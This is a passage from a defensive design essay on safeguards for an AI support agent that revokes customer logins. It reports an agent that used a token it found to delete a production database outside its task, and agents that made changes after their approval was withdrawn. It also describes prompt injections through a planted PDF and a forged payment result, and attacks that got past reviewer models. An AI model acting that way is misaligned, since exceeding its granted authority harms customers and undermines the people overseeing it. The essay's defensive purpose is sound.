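5. Choose the safeguard by severity. End sessions at once. Before disabling a user or cancelling a key, get confirmation from the customer. Before closing a workspace, get confirmation and then wait.
6. Repeat the lookups at the moment of execution.

If any lookup fails or returns a blank, the software refuses the revocation. The model's stated reason is logged but does not affect the decision.

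The vendor's abuse and billing teams don't belong to any customer, so they need their own entry in the policy. For these teams, the software looks for a case in the vendor's internal system, rather than a delegation, and a named employee must have decided that case. The agent may gather material for the case but is not allowed to record the decision.

Every fact in the procedure has to come from a record that the model can't write:

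| Fact | Accepted source | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's tenant | Signed login | Sender's name or email signature |
| Target's tenant | Account database | A tenant name in the ticket |
| Requester's role | Membership list | A job title in the ticket |
| Kind of revocation | The vendor's fixed list of tools | The model's description of the action |
| Customer's approval | The confirmation service's own record | A message that says the customer approved |

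Amit (2026), a researcher at the security company Akamai, shows in *From Recon to Free Flights* what can happen without the last of these rules. In the example, a fictional travel agent may book a flight only after a successful payment. The attacker puts a forged payment result into the conversation, and the agent accepts it as real. Amit's remedy is for the booking tool to look up the payment in the database itself. Alder could forge an identity check result in the same way, but the forgery would have no effect if the software never consults the conversation.

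Mellafe Zuvic applies the rule about sources very strictly, allowing no part of the policy to come from a model's output, even indirectly and even if the model produced it offline. That would stop a vendor from having a model draft the list of roles from customers' contracts. The rule also covers the contact details used to choose who receives a confirmation, if the support agent can edit them.

Here is how the policy handles four tickets:

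| Ticket | Requester and target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's employee asks for the removal of Birch's administrator | Alder, Birch | Refused, because the tenants differ and no delegation exists |
| Birch's bookkeeper attaches Alder's PDF to a query | Birch, Birch | Refused, because a bookkeeper may not disable anyone |
| Birch's owner attaches Alder's PDF to a query | Birch, Birch | Held for confirmation |
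| Alder reports Birch for fraud, and the abuse team's agent tries to suspend Birch | Vendor, Birch | Refused until an employee has decided the case |

The owner's ticket is the hard case because he is allowed to remove the administrator, and the software can't detect that the request came from the PDF. But when the vendor asks whether he wants her login disabled, he will probably say no, since he wrote in about a quote.

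### Approvals that lapse

The owner may approve a removal on Monday and change his mind on Tuesday, while the agent is still working on the ticket. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what agents do when an approval lapses before they act. None of the tests removed a customer's access, but in some, agents changed an address or returned or cancelled an order in a simulated online shop. Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just before the agent made the change. Without a check at that moment, five models made 13 unauthorised changes in 15 runs. The shop benchmark's scorer gave all 13 full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

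A larger experiment used 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to a record. The agent's instructions were to make the change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval lapsed or one of the conditions changed. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Agent received a notice | Agent could look up the status |
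|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API blocked the other runs under its cybersecurity rules. GPT-5.6 did well with the status tool because it used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models often didn't. A notice helped every model, but it can come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had already sent the change along with its preparations.

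These were synthetic tasks, run once per condition, so the counts don't estimate how often approvals lapse in practice. They do show that models given the rule often broke it. No unauthorised change went through when the service checked the approval as it made the change, but this follows from the design, since the service and the scorer applied the same rule.

In another experiment, one service kept the approvals and another kept the tickets. A program that reread the approval before sending the change caught approvals that had already lapsed, but it missed all 15 that lapsed between the rereading and the change. To prevent this, the software has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step.

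A vendor that keeps roles and logins in the same database can check the approval and make the change in one ordinary transaction. If they are in separate systems, Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approval service to issue a permit for one exact change, which the other service uses up when it makes that change. An unused permit stays valid until it expires, even if the approval is withdrawn, so its lifetime should be short. In the study, checking the approval, issuing the permit and using it typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. An outside login provider may not accept such permits. The vendor can then only check immediately before calling the provider, which leaves a small gap in which the approval could be withdrawn.

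A human approval step doesn't close the gap by itself. LangChain's optional approval step runs the call after a person answers, without checking whether anything has changed since the request. Santos-Grueiro ran 23 cases in which something changed during the wait. All 28 resulting changes went through without authority, whereas a check at execution refused all of them.

The software also has to check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose Birch's owner approves the removal of a trainee on Monday. On Tuesday she becomes the delivery manager, and he approves her removal again but then withdraws the second approval. A program that looks separately for "an approval still in force" and "an approval given for her current role" finds Monday's for the first and Tuesday's for the second. It then removes her, although no approval in force covers her current role.

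### Asking the customer

Out-of-band confirmation means getting approval through a channel the requester doesn't control. For the ticket with the PDF, the vendor can ask Birch's owner on his registered phone, because Alder wrote the text but doesn't have the phone. The vendor shouldn't leave the decision to the administrator whose login would be revoked, because a dishonest administrator could block her own removal.

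Software should write the question from the vendor's records: "Disable the login of Birch's only administrator?" If the model wrote it, the owner might read Alder's version, such as "Clean up a duplicate account?" Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about approvals in agent products, most for the agent software OpenClaw. In 12, the product did something the approval hadn't covered. In one of these, it ran a command with arguments the approver couldn't see.

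The vendor should ask Birch's owner to confirm a revocation only after the request passes the checks on tenant and role. Otherwise Alder could send ticket after ticket until the owner approved one by mistake. If nobody answers, the revocation shouldn't happen. This will annoy some customers, for instance when the owner is on a flight and a departing employee still has her login. The administrator can end that employee's sessions in the meantime.

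### Delay and restoration

Railway, the hosting company from the earlier outage, gave customers 48 hours to undo a database deletion made through its dashboard, but an older programming interface deleted immediately. A customer's AI agent used that interface to delete a production database. The agent had been working on something unrelated when it found a Railway access token on the customer's computer. The customer was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also made the backups appear unavailable.

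Railway recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the older interface, and the company now delays deleting the backups too. The customer's own agent did the damage, not another tenant, but a support vendor could make the same mistake by putting a delay on the staff console and forgetting the interface its agent uses. ScopeGate also protects only the calls that pass through it, so the agent should have no access to a credential that works without the checks.

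Forty-eight hours is short for a small business. If Alder gets Birch's workspace deleted on a Friday evening, the data is gone by Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone at Birch has tried to log in. According to AWS's *CloseAccount*, when an organisation closes one of its accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the account stays suspended for 90 days and AWS's support staff can reopen it. The account's contents are unavailable during that time, so Birch would keep its data but still lose its bid.

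To protect the bid, the vendor has to delay the suspension itself or reverse it quickly. A quick reversal takes some preparation:

- Before disabling a user, the software saves her groups, roles and connected applications, so that it can put them back in one step.
- It suspends users instead of deactivating them wherever the login provider offers both.
- It notifies the owner and every administrator at the addresses on file before the change, including the person who has lost access.
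- It provides a way to object that doesn't require a login.

Only someone with authority over the account should be able to reverse the change directly. If Birch has removed a thief, a notice with an "undo" button would let the thief back in.

### Caps on revocations

A cap limits how many revocations can run in a given time. Atlassian's script had probably deleted about 300 sites by the time the first customer complained. A cap of ten an hour would have limited the deletions to ten by then.

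According to AWS, an organisation can close up to 250 accounts or 20% of its accounts, whichever is higher, in any 30 days, with a maximum of 1,000. Customers can't raise the limit, and only three closures can be in progress at once. An organisation with 200 accounts could still lose them all within the limit, so the limit mainly protects larger organisations.

When Okta imports changes from a company's staff directory, it stops if the changes would take an application away from more than 20% of that application's users, as Okta's *Import safeguards* explains. This default applies to applications with more than 100 users. When an import stops, an administrator has to choose whether to resume or cancel it, according to Okta's *Resolve import safeguard warnings on the Import Monitoring dashboard*.

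The cap also stops legitimate removals. In *high user amount offboarding help*, a thread on Okta's support forum, the customer 9up76 reported that an import had stopped because it would have removed 120 of 173 assignments. The customer wanted those people removed, and 20 to 40 of them still had access. Someone replied with instructions for temporarily switching off the safeguard. Customers who often need to do that may leave it off.

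No sensible cap on revocations would stop Alder, which needs only one. A cap shared by all customers could even help Alder. If the vendor allowed ten revocations an hour in total, Alder could use them up by removing its own test users, and Birch couldn't remove a thief until the next hour. The vendor should count each customer's revocations separately. When the total across the service looks abnormal, the vendor should alert its staff and let them decide whether to stop the agent.

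### Why a second reader is a weak check

A vendor might prefer to have a person or another model approve each revocation. Anthropic tested both on its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

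Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with a model that reviews each command, and the testers were working on practice code with nothing of their own to lose. A vendor's support staff may take more care over real accounts. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, since they were just as low at the start. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. They seem to pay more attention to requests that are more substantial and less frequent.

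The reviewing model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It is much better than a tired person, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 11% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would succeed about 69% of the time. The safety organisation Apollo Research built attacks to get past the reviewer, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no reviewer and 5.83% with OpenAI's own reviewer.

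Those reviewers were looking for commands that are dangerous in themselves. Disabling a duplicate account is routine, and Alder's request is wrong only because of who sent it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow a risky action if it lacks context about the user's environment. A second model that reads Alder's ticket gets the same false story as the first. The vendor could also show it the membership records, but ordinary software could use those records to compare the two tenants without the model's error rate.

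Zhao writes that Pylon won't let the agent that investigates a ticket pass a summary to the agent that answers customers, because a summary hides an injection from the audit trail without neutralising it. A summary written for a human reviewer also hides the injection, which makes the reviewer's job harder.

People should still judge fraud reports, court orders and disputes between founders. Each reviewer should get few cases and see the vendor's records beside the requester's claims. The vendor can occasionally insert fake requests to measure how many its reviewers catch. A second model can flag odd tickets, but its approval should never override a failed check.

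### A leaked key

If a key appears on a public website, the vendor should be able to pause it on its own authority as soon as a program confirms that the key works, without waiting for Birch's administrator to answer her phone.

Pausing a key, unlike cancelling it, can be reversed. AWS already lets its customers deactivate an access key and reactivate it later. If the report was a mistake, Birch's administrator can switch the key back on without reinstalling anything. The pause should affect only the reported key, not users, other keys or workspaces. The vendor should tell Birch's administrators immediately and keep the key paused until one of them answers, because a pause that ended automatically would let a thief use the key again.

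Birch's website may still stop passing on enquiries, perhaps over a weekend, but the staff can log in and finish the bid. Alder could use the rule against Birch only if it had one of Birch's keys, and it could then already read or change whatever that key gives access to.

### A stolen administrator account

Confirmation can fail if a thief has taken over the administrator's account, because he then passes the software's checks as a verified Birch administrator with the right role. If the confirmation goes to her mailbox and he controls that too, he can approve his own request.

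The vendor can make this harder by sending confirmations to a registered phone, waiting a week before accepting a new number, and sending a warning to the old number during that week. For closing a workspace or removing several users, the vendor can require a second person at the customer to agree. These measures delay honest customers whenever someone changes phone numbers, and a business with only one administrator has to name another person in advance.

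If the thief has the phone as well, or there is nobody else to ask, the vendor's staff have to take over. They can call the number in the original contract, or ask for the recovery code that Birch printed when it signed up. While they check, the vendor should block deletions, removals and changes to contact details, but let everyone who is logged in keep working.

Suppose 50 of the vendor's 5,000 customers need this each year, and each case takes three hours of an employee's time. At $25 an hour, a case costs $75, most of a month's fee from a customer that pays $100. The cost to the customer is likely to be higher. If Birch is completely locked out for the two days the check takes, it loses about $1,000 by the earlier estimate. Genuine owners who have lost their recovery code and changed their number will wait longer.

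A thief can also attack the fallback by deceiving support staff, as the Marks & Spencer attackers did. One who already has Birch's records could answer many of the questions staff might ask. If he convinces them, Birch has only the rest of the waiting period to get its workspace back.
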